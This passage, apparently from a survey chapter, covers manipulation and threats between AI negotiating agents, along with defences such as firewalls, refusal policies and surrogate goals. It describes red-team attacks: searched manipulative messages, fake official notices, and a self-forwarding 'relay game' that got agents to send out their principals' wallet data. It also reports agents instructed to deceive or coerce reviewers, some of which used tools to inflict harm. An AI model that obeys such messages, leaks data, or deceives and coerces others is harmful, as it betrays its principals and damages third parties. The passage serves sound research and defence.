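| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker got about half the surplus from every model, so all six looked like sound negotiators. After it, all six lost money on average, even though they could have refused any deal at no cost. GPT-5.2 sometimes did refuse. Every deal creates a surplus of 40, so the two averages imply that GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 on each deal.

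Most of the winning messages contained no injection. Some redefined how to calculate each side's gain, so that the smaller share looked like the larger one. Others imitated official notices saying that high bids would not count, or falsely claimed that a technical fault made it safest to commit first. A few told the target to disregard its earlier reasoning about price. Wang and colleagues note that a conventional security check would pass many of these messages as harmless. The attacker also gained in an auction, a two-party sale and a game about funding a shared project.

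Wang and colleagues then gave the target model the transcripts of its worst defeats, had it summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the top of its instructions. Against the same attacker, every model went from a loss to a gain, but the gains ranged from 1.6 to 9.3, when an even split would give 20. The rules seem to have helped the agents refuse losing deals more than win good ones.

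### Why passing known tests is not enough

Wang and colleagues also had the program search for new attacks on the improved agents. In preliminary results, most of the agents held up, but a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair, so a rule against one false notice may not block a different one.

A fixed set of tests measures only how an agent handles messages that someone has already thought of. Sonnet 4.5's clean record in Magentic Marketplace, for example, covers five kinds of text. A real counterparty can see which messages fail and then try others. If it can rent the same model, it can also practise on it in private, though it would have to guess what instructions the principal gave the agent. Thousands of principals may use nearly identical agents, so a message that works on one may work on many.

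A better test measures how much an agent loses to an opponent that has searched for manipulative messages up to a stated limit, such as 1,000 practice negotiations. The agent could still lose more to an opponent that searches longer.

### When a message travels

An agent that accepts a manipulative message may pass it on. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents post in forums, send private messages and trade. Each agent works for a person and runs on a version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.

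In one test, an attacker sent one agent a single message presented as a relay game. The message asked the agent to send back its principal's private wallet data and forward the request to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. This took over 100 model calls, which the agents' principals would have had to pay for.

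Another attack exploited agents' habit of checking claims. The attacker set up three accounts with official-sounding names. Each told the target agent about the same invented audit and gave the other two as references. Many agents checked with those references and then handed over details of their private conversations.

The same trick would work on a buyer's agent that hears of a rival bid of 90. If the agent writes to the bidder to check the bid, using an address the seller supplied, the seller may be the one who answers. The agent needs to get the bidder's contact details from another source, such as a company register.

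False claims also gathered support from agents with nothing to gain. After the attacker got one agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour, 42 agents left 299 comments, and some made up further evidence. Attackers can use similar methods to build coalitions. A small fraction of agents, however, adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

### Influence without an attack

Agents can also sway each other through ordinary sales talk. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises three studies from the software company Salesforce. The one closest to commerce is *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), in which agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the car's model and the warranty. The agents ran mainly on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B.

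The final price correlated much more strongly with the first price either side proposed than with how much each side cared about price. This pattern, called *anchoring*, also affects people. A seller's agent can try to exploit it simply by making a high first offer. However, the researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so the correlation can't show exactly how much a higher opening would gain.

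In some runs, Cosentino and colleagues told one side what the other cared about most. Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities mainly used them to please the buyer. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal), buyers gained 0.07 and sellers lost 0.04. When sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred, they got less than $1,000 extra on the price. An agent this accommodating can give away value to a counterparty that just states its wishes.

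Images can make manipulative messages more persuasive. Venkit and colleagues used *MMPersuade*, a benchmark from Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), to test how well a seller's agent could steer a buyer's agent away from the product it preferred. In sales scenarios, adding images made the seller about 17% more persuasive than it was with text alone. In tests with misinformation, a written description of a misleading image made models more cautious, but the image itself made them easier to sway. Larger models were also susceptible. A safety check that reads only text would miss the image.

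The third study, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), covers 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 agents. One agent argued for a policy, such as a climate measure, and the researchers measured the other agents' opinions after each of ten rounds. In four of the five networks, 69% to 83% of agents moved clearly towards the persuader's position. In the most densely connected network, only 22% to 52% did. When a second persuader argued the opposite side, the agents' final opinions were close to those the model gives without any discussion.

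Agents not assigned to persuade anyone also passed the arguments on, but with less effect than the persuaders. Venkit and colleagues stress that fewer than 0.2% of messages admitted a change of mind. The underlying paper also found a softer position in 12.4% of messages, so the transcripts showed more of the shift than the first figure suggests. The agents had no money at stake, and the researchers assigned their starting opinions, so a shift on climate policy is weak evidence that an agent would accept a worse price.

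### Training and written rules

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of manipulation until it resists them. The loyalty training covered earlier raised the rate of correct decisions by 12 to 29 percentage points when evidence was manipulated. Wang and colleagues try to get the same result by putting rules in the agent's instructions, which takes fewer resources than training. They leave training on the attack transcripts for future work.

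Neither experiment measured how many good deals the extra suspicion would prevent. Some honest messages resemble manipulation. A hospital's agent may truthfully say that its purchasing software refuses any payment above a set amount, and a seller's agent that has learned to dismiss such claims could lose the sale. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to test the more suspicious agents against honest counterparties with unusual constraints.

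A hard price limit would have prevented every sale of coffee beans at a loss, but it would not have stopped the price from falling from $6 to $4.10. An agent with such a limit therefore still needs some ability to resist manipulation.

### Filters between agents

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes a personal firewall that checks messages before the agent sees them. Ordinary code checks that the message has the right form, and a model isolated from the agent checks whether it fits the principal's policies and the sender's authority. The firewall could also block angry or threatening messages if the agent's model tends to give in to them. The paper reports no measurements of this design, and blocking an angry message could hide the other side's real final offer from the agent.

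Abdelnabi and colleagues doubt that any filter can recognise manipulation reliably, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes. One of their two firewalls therefore works on the principal's own data, making facts less specific before the agent sees them. A home address becomes a region, for example, and an exact age becomes "adult". The counterparty's messages cannot influence this firewall because it never reads them.

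They tested this on travel planning, with GPT-5 as the user's agent. Attempts to extract private data succeeded 89% of the time without the firewall and 29% with it. The success rate of attempts to change the agent's choices or actions fell from 55% to 31%, because many of them first needed a private fact. The agent also completed slightly more of its task with the firewall. An all-or-nothing filter did worse. In a comparison on half of the user profiles, 67% of attempts to extract data still succeeded against it, because it let facts relevant to the trip through in full detail.

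### Structured offers in place of free text

Abdelnabi and colleagues' other firewall removes the counterparty's wording altogether. It works in three steps:

1. A language model converts the message into a fixed form, with fields such as price per night and cancellation policy.
2. Ordinary code checks each field and deletes anything the form doesn't allow.
3. The code replaces names with neutral labels, so that a hotel whose name contains an instruction reaches the agent as "hotel_3".

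The format has no field for flattery or false urgency, so they never reach the agent. Even if a message manipulates the model in the first step, the code in the second step removes whatever doesn't fit the format. The table shows how often attempts to change an agent's choices or actions succeeded in travel planning, without the firewalls and with both.

| Model | Successful attacks | Share of the task completed |
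|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% → 3.3% | 95.4% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% → 2.3% | 90.3% → 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% → 1.2% | 78.9% → 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% → 1.1% | 94.3% → 98.1% |

The conversion step accounted for most of this reduction, and on its own it cut GPT-5's rate to 1.1%. Across all the domains tested, about three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded were attempts to sell the user something unwanted. A costly add-on is a valid entry on an insurance form, so the agent has to work out for itself that its principal doesn't need it.

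False facts also pass through the firewall if they are in the right format. For example, an invented rival bid of 90 can be entered in the field for rival bids just like a real one. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that the firewall could make this worse, because it removes the pushy wording that might have made the agent suspicious. A fixed format doesn't prevent anchoring either, since an extreme opening price is a valid number. Cosentino and colleagues' agents already submitted their offers in a fixed format, and the first price still had an anchoring effect.

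The table measures how much of a travel plan the agent completed, not how many deals it lost. The nearest measurement of lost deals comes from Cosentino and colleagues, who required agents to fill in a template before every offer, stating what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals that closed were no more efficient. With 100 negotiations per condition, the rise could be chance. Two batches with neither the template nor shared information had failure rates of 13% and 5%. The template also structured the agents' planning and still let them write what they liked, so a ban on free text might cause more or fewer failed negotiations.

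Agents behind such a firewall might close fewer deals. The warm agents that closed more deals in the MIT tournament also thanked their counterparts and used positive language more often. A converter would delete this friendly wording, which may itself have helped to close deals.

A fixed message format also limits a negotiation to the terms its designers thought of. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a program that forwards messages between two agents only if they fit an agreed format. Adapting the program to a new kind of negotiation requires a new format file. If the file for machine parts has fields for price and quantity but none for the payment date, the seller's agent can't offer a lower price in exchange for payment on delivery, even when both sides would gain from it.

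## Threats and binding commitments

Suppose the machine-part seller also services the buyer's older machines, which earns the seller 5 and is worth 20 to the buyer. The two agents are about to settle on a price of 80 when the seller's agent writes, "Make it 90, or we stop servicing your other machines." A filter against manipulation should not block this message, because if it is true, it affects the buyer's interests. The buyer's agent has to decide whether to believe it and whether to give in.

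### Threats, warnings, offers and walking away

The message is a threat because stopping the service would harm the buyer, and the seller has no other reason to stop, since it would lose 5 by doing so. Three other kinds of message can sound just as harsh.

| The seller's agent writes | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Under 80, we don't sell." | Walking away | Refusing leaves the buyer with no deal, as if the talks had never begun |
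| "For 90, we'll add a year's service." | Offer | A buyer that had no service before loses nothing by refusing |
| "At 65, we'd have to close our service depot." | Warning, if true | The seller would close the depot to save money, not to punish the buyer |
| "Make it 90, or we stop servicing your other machines." | Threat | The seller would hurt itself in order to hurt the buyer |

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished threats from other announcements by the speaker's incentive to carry them out. A firm that announces it will match a rival's price cut is describing what it would want to do anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would rather not strike, even after the employer refuses.

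Researchers who label transcripts need a definition of a threat that they can apply to the words alone. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) counts a message as threatening if it attaches bad consequences to refusal in order to pressure the partner. In the game it studies, taking too much of a resource cancels the round for both agents. An agent makes a threat if it says it will trigger this rule unless it gets the stone it wants, but not if it only explains the rule.

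Whether a proposal counts as a threat can depend on the baseline used for "harm" and "otherwise". Suppose the seller has serviced the buyer's machines for free for ten years, without a contract. Losing the service is a harm compared with what the buyer has come to expect, but if the baseline is what the buyer is entitled to, the seller is offering a part and continued service for 90, which the buyer is free to refuse.

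Philosophers have argued over the same problem. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Robert Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. This is a threat to withhold the drug if the baseline is the usual sale, but an offer if the baseline is a world in which nobody supplies the drug. Nozick used the baseline the recipient prefers, here the usual sale, so he counted the demand as a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline at all. As the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

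Looking at the seller's incentives helps with the free service, but only if the buyer's agent can work them out. Any self-interested seller would be glad to stop the service if it costs the seller 2 and brings nothing in return, but stopping hurts the seller if the service wins it orders for parts. *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by its payoffs. Among other conditions, surrender must leave the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat must hurt the threatener. These conditions are exact once everyone agrees on the default, but the default is what is in dispute over the free service.

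### When giving in costs less

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) models a threat as a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes the victim.

If the buyer gives in, it pays 10 more for the part. If it refuses, assume the sale still goes ahead at 80 and the buyer loses the service, worth 20, with probability *p*. Refusing then costs 20*p* on average, so giving in is cheaper when *p* is above 10/20, or one half. In general, the victim should give in if the chance that the threatener will act exceeds the loss from giving in divided by the harm. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, Casselman gives an example in which the victim loses 20 by giving in and the harm is 100, so the threshold is one fifth.

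A threatener can therefore make up for weak credibility by asking for less. If the seller demanded 82 instead of 90, the threshold would fall to one tenth, and the threat could work even if the buyer thought it was probably a bluff.

The rule also shows how an agent's stakes can differ from its principal's. Casselman retells Ellsberg's story of an elderly woman who gave a New York bank teller a note. It said the glass in front of her held acid, which she would throw in his face unless he filled a bag with cash. He handed over $3,420. Since he would have suffered the injury but the bank would lose the money, even a small chance that the liquid was acid justified paying. A language-model agent should count only its principal's losses when it applies the rule.

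Paying is less worthwhile if the seller might stop the service anyway or demand more money later. In the first case, only the reduction in risk counts. For a buyer that expects a 70% chance of losing the service if it refuses and a 30% chance if it pays, that reduction is 40 percentage points, which is below the threshold of one half. In the second case, if paying leads to another demand for 10, giving in costs 20 in total, and the buyer gains nothing by it even when the seller is certain to carry out the threat.

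### Choosing a threat

In Nash's first model, the disagreement point was fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to situations where each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail. These two choices set the disagreement point from which the sides then bargain.

With money to divide, the calculation is short:

1. The seller threatens to stop the service if there is no deal. Failure would then cost the seller 5 and the buyer 20.
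2. A deal creates a surplus of 40 and also avoids that damage of 25, so it is worth 65 more than failure.
3. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of 65. The seller ends up with −5 + 32.5 = 27.5 and the buyer with −20 + 32.5 = 12.5.

The threat moves the split from 20/20 to 27.5/12.5 and the price from 80 to 87.5, although the seller never stops the service.

The seller's gain is 20 plus half the difference between the harm to the buyer and the harm to itself. A threat that costs the seller 12 and the buyer 10 would cut the seller's gain to 19. Each side therefore looks for the threat with the largest difference in its favour. If the buyer can answer with a threat that costs itself 5 and the seller 20, the two threats cancel out and the price returns to 80, but a breakdown would now cost each side 25.

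Only the difference between the two sides' losses matters in this model, so a threat that costs the seller 50 and the buyer 65 is as good as one that costs them 5 and 20. Yet hardly any buyer would believe that a seller would lose 50 over the price of a part worth 100. Nash's model avoids this problem by assuming that something compels each side to carry out its threat. Without that assumption, if the buyer refuses to give in, even a seller that made the smaller threat will keep the service going to save the 5. A buyer that foresees this will insist on 80.

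Osborne and Pitchik, in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, applied the model to cartels, whose members can threaten each other with a price war. They valued it for predicting a single outcome, whereas many models of collusion allow a wide range of outcomes. But they acknowledged that it lacks a well-formulated explanation of why each party would act as the model requires. The 27.5 is best read as the value of a threat that the seller has already made binding.

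### Power from tying one's own hands

A *commitment* binds a party to a future action or penalizes the party for not taking it. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he can truthfully tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit.

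The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Contracts that bind a bargainer often just add another person to the negotiation. The commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has a business that depends on never renegotiating.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. Schelling added another method, breaking the threat into small pieces. For example, the seller could cancel one service visit for each week that the buyer refuses. Each cancellation does the seller little harm, and the first two give the buyer evidence that the seller will carry out the third.

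The buyer can defend itself with similar methods. If it signs a service contract with another firm before the talks begin, the seller's threat is empty. The buyer can also limit what its agent may discuss. Schelling describes trade negotiators who have authority over only cheese and cars, so the other side can't usefully threaten them with a tariff on something else. An AI agent with authority over one part and no instructions about servicing is in the same position, as long as the seller can't contact the buyer's head office directly. The restriction also rules out some useful trades, as a fixed message format does.

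### Sending an agent as a commitment

Schelling noticed that using an agent can be a commitment if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. Suppose the machine-part buyer sends an agent that can't pay more than 70 and can't contact its principal before the deadline. If the seller knows this, it must choose between 70 and no sale, and the buyer gains 30 instead of 20.

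Delegating to an agent can bind a principal to cooperate, as well as to demand more, when the other side can see the agent's contract. In 1991, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai studied principals who send agents to play a game for them under contracts that everyone can read. Such contracts can support efficient outcomes that the principals could not have reached by playing themselves, because each contract changes what its agent wants to do and the other side can rely on that change.

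In 1991, Michael Katz examined contracts that the other side can't read. In the simplest case, they don't work as commitments. A buyer that announces a limit of 70 would still rather have its agent accept 80 than lose the part, so it has reason to set the limit at 100 in the agent's actual instructions. The seller knows this and ignores the announcement. Katz found exceptions when a contract must also deal with another problem, such as an agent that dislikes risk, because that problem limits the incentives the principal can choose.

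AI agents fall somewhere between these cases. A counterparty might learn about one from its weights, its instructions or its track record.

A counterparty can practise on a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. But no one can predict the model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, and the counterparty still needs proof that the same model is in the talks. Instructions are easier to read, but a principal who shows them reveals any secrets they contain, and a second set of instructions might override them. The most convincing commitment may be a few lines of ordinary code that block any price above 70. A platform that hosts both agents could run this code and refuse to change it until the talks end.

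A track record requires no access to the agent's workings, but it takes a long time to build. Refusing 30 threats out of 30 is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an agent that gives in to almost 10% of threats. The record also loses much of its value when the principal changes the model or edits the instructions, which takes minutes.

Being easy to observe helps only an agent whose behaviour is worth showing, which rules out one that will accept 100.

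### Agents that read each other's code

Two agents that can see each other's code can make their commitments conditional. Suppose the buyer has a threat equal to the seller's. Either side can move the split by 7.5 in its favor if it alone makes a threat, but the two threats together cancel out. Preparing a threat costs 4. The table gives the seller's gain first.

| | Buyer doesn't prepare | Buyer prepares |
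|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't prepare | 20, 20 | 12.5, 23.5 |
| Seller prepares | 23.5, 12.5 | 16, 16 |

Whatever the other does, each side gains by preparing, so both prepare and get 16 instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each side submits a program that receives the text of the other's program before it acts. The seller submits: "If the other program is identical to this one, don't prepare a threat; otherwise, prepare one." If the buyer submits the same text, neither side prepares a threat and each gets 20. A buyer that submits anything else gets at most 16. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

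Tennenholtz's programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly, so a single extra space can prevent cooperation. Later designs test the other program's behaviour instead. In one by Caspar Oesterheld, each program usually simulates the other and copies what it does, but cooperates outright with a small probability so that the simulations eventually stop. A negotiator could roughly approximate this by running a copy of the other side's language model a few hundred times, though the model could behave differently in the real talks.

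Program equilibrium also does not determine the price. Suitable programs can support almost any division that gives each side at least what it could secure alone, including one in which the seller takes 39 of the 40. The agents still have to negotiate which programs to submit.

### When commitments collide

Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and whose signed offers bind them. If their letters cross, both are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. In the machine-part negotiation, suppose the seller can either wait or commit to a price of 90, and the buyer can wait or commit to 70. The seller's gain is again listed first.

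| | Buyer waits | Buyer commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller waits | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Seller commits to 90 | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to commit if the other will wait, and to wait if the other will commit. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither side knows who will go first, there is an equilibrium in which each commits half the time. The deal then fails a quarter of the time, and each side gains 15 on average instead of 20.

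Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) explained why sensible bargainers would take that risk. In Crawford's model, a bargainer who tries to commit doesn't know in advance how costly it will be to back down. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that each attempt holds with probability 0.4, and that a side whose attempt fails is free to give way:

- If only the seller tries, it gains 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24, which beats the 20 from waiting.
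- If both try, both commitments hold with probability 0.16 and the deal fails. Otherwise the two share 40, so each gains 16.8 on average.
- If the seller waits while the buyer tries, the seller gains 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16, which is less than 16.8.

Each side now does better by trying to commit, whatever the other side does. So both try, and 16% of deals fail even though both sides know a price of 80 would suit them. When a commitment might not hold, trying to make one is less risky and therefore more tempting.

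*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI systems that could alter their own code. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to commitments it has learned of, so each such agent wants to bind itself before it learns of the other's. The agents therefore commit while they still know little. In Kokotajlo's example, two systems separately decide to punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

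The machine-part sale with a price cap of 84 is a small example of this. Nash's solution gives a price of 80, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives 75. If the seller's agent punishes offers below 80 and the buyer's agent punishes demands above 75, they will punish each other, each defending a price it considers fair.

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent that foresaw the danger might not wait to learn more before committing, because each agent gains by moving a little earlier than the other. Kokotajlo accepts that waiting would be better for everyone. To the objection that people seldom make or carry out ruinous threats, Kokotajlo answers that people can't rewrite themselves, while software can make a lifelong commitment by changing a line of code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one. It has so far been mild for commercial agents, since a firm whose agent keeps losing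 sales can change the settings the next day.

Other replies try to make collisions between commitments less harmful. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, first argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating the other until it had committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The remaining, narrower claim is that when two commitments overlap slightly, the agents can keep the overlap from becoming a disaster.

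A proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how that could work. An agent sometimes accepts an offer it considers unfair, but just rarely enough that the other side does no better than it would with a fair offer. In the capped sale, a buyer that insists on 75 gains 25 from each deal, compared with 20 at the price the seller considers fair. If the seller accepts 75 in 79% of cases, the buyer averages 19.75 and would have done slightly better by offering 80. The disagreement about fairness then prevents about a fifth of the deals instead of all of them. A seller bound to this rule needs to know what the buyer gains at each price, but does not have to share the buyer's idea of fairness.

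### Why states fight when a bargain exists

War presents the same puzzle, because states can end up fighting even when a peaceful division would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and state A would win with probability 0.6. A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70.

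*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states go to war. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. If B puts A's chance of winning at only 0.3, B expects 60 from war and will concede at most 40, while A demands at least 50. A could say that it is stronger than B thinks, but B has little reason to believe this because a weak state would say the same.

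The other answer is that states can't always commit to keep a bargain. If A is growing stronger and would soon win a war with probability 0.9, it will then be able to demand at least 80. Both would prefer a promise by A to settle for 65 permanently over fighting now, but B can't hold A to it. B may choose to fight now for an expected 30 rather than wait for 20 or less. Fearon also considers a prize that the parties can't divide, such as a holy site, but finds this explanation less convincing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that states could trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. It argues that the two main causes, particularly the lack of commitment, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as states compete over advanced AI.

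AI negotiators could reduce both causes by exchanging verified facts and making binding promises. But a state that proves its strength may have to reveal where its weapons are, which can change who would win. A mechanism that lets a party bind itself to a promise might also let it bind itself to a threat.

### How language models respond to coercion

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one language-model agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another. When told to coerce, the agent also had tools for causing trouble, such as filing a bad performance report on the other agent or damaging the standing of a named employee. In three of the settings, the target was a reviewer with good grounds to reject a plan that broke privacy rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered method.

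Telling the agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their decision. Reviewers never gave the threat as a reason in their approval messages.

Threats may have contributed even less than the 6 points suggest. Coercing agents also argued their case, and 42% of the coercion transcripts contained a false claim. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever threatened a reviewer and won approval 18% of the time, the same as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98% of its transcripts. Smith and colleagues also consider another explanation, that the arguments gave reviewers a respectable excuse for yielding to pressure they didn't mention, and which explanation is right can't be determined from the written approvals.

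Smith and colleagues' scheduling task is closer to a negotiation than a review is, because a reviewer has a policy to apply and no reason to compromise. Two agents had to agree on a meeting time, and one of them tried to get its preferred slot. When it negotiated fairly, it got that slot 2.7% of the time.

| Instruction to the agent | Got its preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
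| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion often won the slot, but it ended almost half of the talks without a meeting, which cancelled most of the average gain. The coercion runs had a limit of 8 turns instead of 12, which may have raised the failure rate. Most failures occurred when the target ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In those talks, the target tended to offer a compromise while the coercing agent held out for more. Targets that resisted avoided a bad slot, but their principals got no meeting.

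Models differ much more in whether they make threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened reviewers in nearly every transcript when told to coerce, while the Claude models almost never did. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* similarly found that when one AI managed another that refused a task, all the models except Anthropic's escalated to threats. Presenting the two agents as manager and subordinate, instead of as peers, produced high levels of coercion. It also made the models more likely to suspect a test, so their behaviour in real workplaces could differ. Smith and colleagues also cite war games in which language models made threats and acted on them.

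Stubbornness can do more damage than forceful language. On *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, false deadlines made almost no difference, but very low offers reduced the agents' rate of faithful success by 7 percentage points and stonewalling reduced it by 9. Agents could always take the dispute to a higher authority when an institution stonewalled, but they did so only 56% of the time.

### A policy of never giving in

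Sellers would have less reason to threaten a buyer if they knew it never gave in. Suppose a buyer that yields to every threat faces 30 threats in 100 negotiations and loses 10 each time, for a total of 300. A buyer that always refuses might face only 10 threats. If sellers carry out half of them and the buyer loses 20 each time, its total loss is 100. Refusing is the better policy as long as sellers carry out fewer than 15 threats.

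A policy of refusing to give in to threats deters a threat only if the other side believes in the policy before making it. Schelling remarks that stubbornness does no good once a committed threat is on its way. A refusal to pay 10 to avoid a harm of 20 is fairly easy to believe. If the seller could stop the buyer's whole production line, costing the buyer 2,000, it would expect the buyer's managers to overrule their agent and pay. The buyer could take away the managers' power to intervene, but then they couldn't correct the agent's mistakes either.

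Refusal deters threats only if threateners also respond to what they learn. An attacker like the one Wang and colleagues built, which keeps only the messages that raise its profit, would soon drop threats that always failed. A sender that threatens thousands of agents at almost no cost, and keeps no record of which ones refused, would keep sending them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a victim's response also signals to others. When thousands of principals use the same model, one refusal is evidence of how all their agents will respond. Each principal then bears the full harm of its own refusal but shares the benefit with the others, so each is tempted to make a private exception and give in.

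The policy depends on the agent's ability to recognise threats. If the agent mistakes honest walk-aways for threats and breaks off the talks, 15 such mistakes in 100 negotiations destroy deals worth 300 to its principal, as much as it would have lost by yielding to every threat. Repeating its offer of 80, as though it had never received the threat, is safer. But this response fails with honest warnings, which the agent should act on. A seller that knows the policy can also disguise a threat by moving the baseline, for example by ending the free service first and then offering to restore it for 10.

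Agents may also need to tell serious threats from silly ones. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) prompted models to ignore a protestor who vows to stop watering their own houseplants, but included a reminder that giving in is sometimes rational. An agent that follows this advice applies something like Ellsberg's rule instead of a policy of never yielding, so a threatener can profit by making its threats more believable.

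The number of threats that would be carried out is the hardest thing to estimate. In Smith and colleagues' review settings, coercing agents used their tools to inflict harm in 65% of transcripts, more often than they made a conditional threat (54%). Those agents were instructed to coerce and lost nothing by using the tools, so a seller that would lose 5 by carrying out a threat might hold back. But threateners can also act by mistake, or to protect their reputation with other victims. One executed threat with a harm of 2,000 does as much damage as 100 with a harm of 20, so the policy suits frequent small threats much better than rare disastrous ones.

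A buyer can make threats unprofitable without refusing every time. Suppose the seller gains 10 if the buyer yields, and has bound itself to stop the service, at a loss of 5, if the buyer refuses. If the buyer yields with probability *y*, the seller gains 10*y* − 5(1 − *y*) on average, which is negative whenever *y* is below one third. A buyer that yields at random a quarter of the time leaves the seller worse off by an average of 1.25 per threat. But if the seller loses nothing by carrying out the threat, any chance that the buyer will yield makes the threat worth making. The buyer can still try to reduce the damage from an executed threat, which is the purpose of surrogate goals.

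## Surrogate goals: making carried-out threats harmless

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that threats will target something the principal doesn't care about. The agent may still give in, and the principal then loses whatever the agent concedes. But if the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the principal isn't harmed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea of surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, named the idea and worked out what it would require. In Baumann's example, Alice worries about death threats, so she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Such spheres don't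 occur naturally, so the new goal doesn't interfere with the rest of her life.

### Burning $100 instead of spending it on adverts

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives the example of a rival that tells a business owner's agent it will spend $100 on negative advertising unless the business leaves the local market. The owner has made the agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising, so the rival can threaten to burn the money instead.

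Suppose leaving the market would cost the owner $200 and earn the rival $200, and the adverts would cost the owner $500.

| | Rival's result | Owner's result if the threat is adverts | Owner's result if the threat is burning money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | +$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Agent refuses and the rival acts | −$100 | −$500 | $0 |

Suppose also that the agent, unable to tell whether the rival is bluffing, yields 60% of the time, and that the rival always carries out its threat when the agent refuses. With the adverts, the owner loses $320 on average. With the burning, the owner loses $120 on average, all of it from the times when the agent yields. The rival gains $80 on average either way, so it has no reason to object to the change.

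The agent must keep treating the burning as a $500 loss, even though it costs the owner nothing. If it refused every threat to burn money, the rival would go back to threatening adverts. This is the main difference from a policy of never giving in, which takes away the threatener's gains and may provoke it to punish the target.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Showing this usually requires knowing what would have happened without the change, which is difficult when two agents bargain. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for Pareto improvements that principals can adopt without predicting how their agents will play.

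In the original game, Γ, the agents reach the outcome Π(Γ). The principals can give their agents a different game, Γ′, by restricting the agents' actions and changing the payoffs the agents pursue. Γ′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if every principal is certain to do at least as well under Π(Γ′) as under Π(Γ), judged by that principal's original payoffs.

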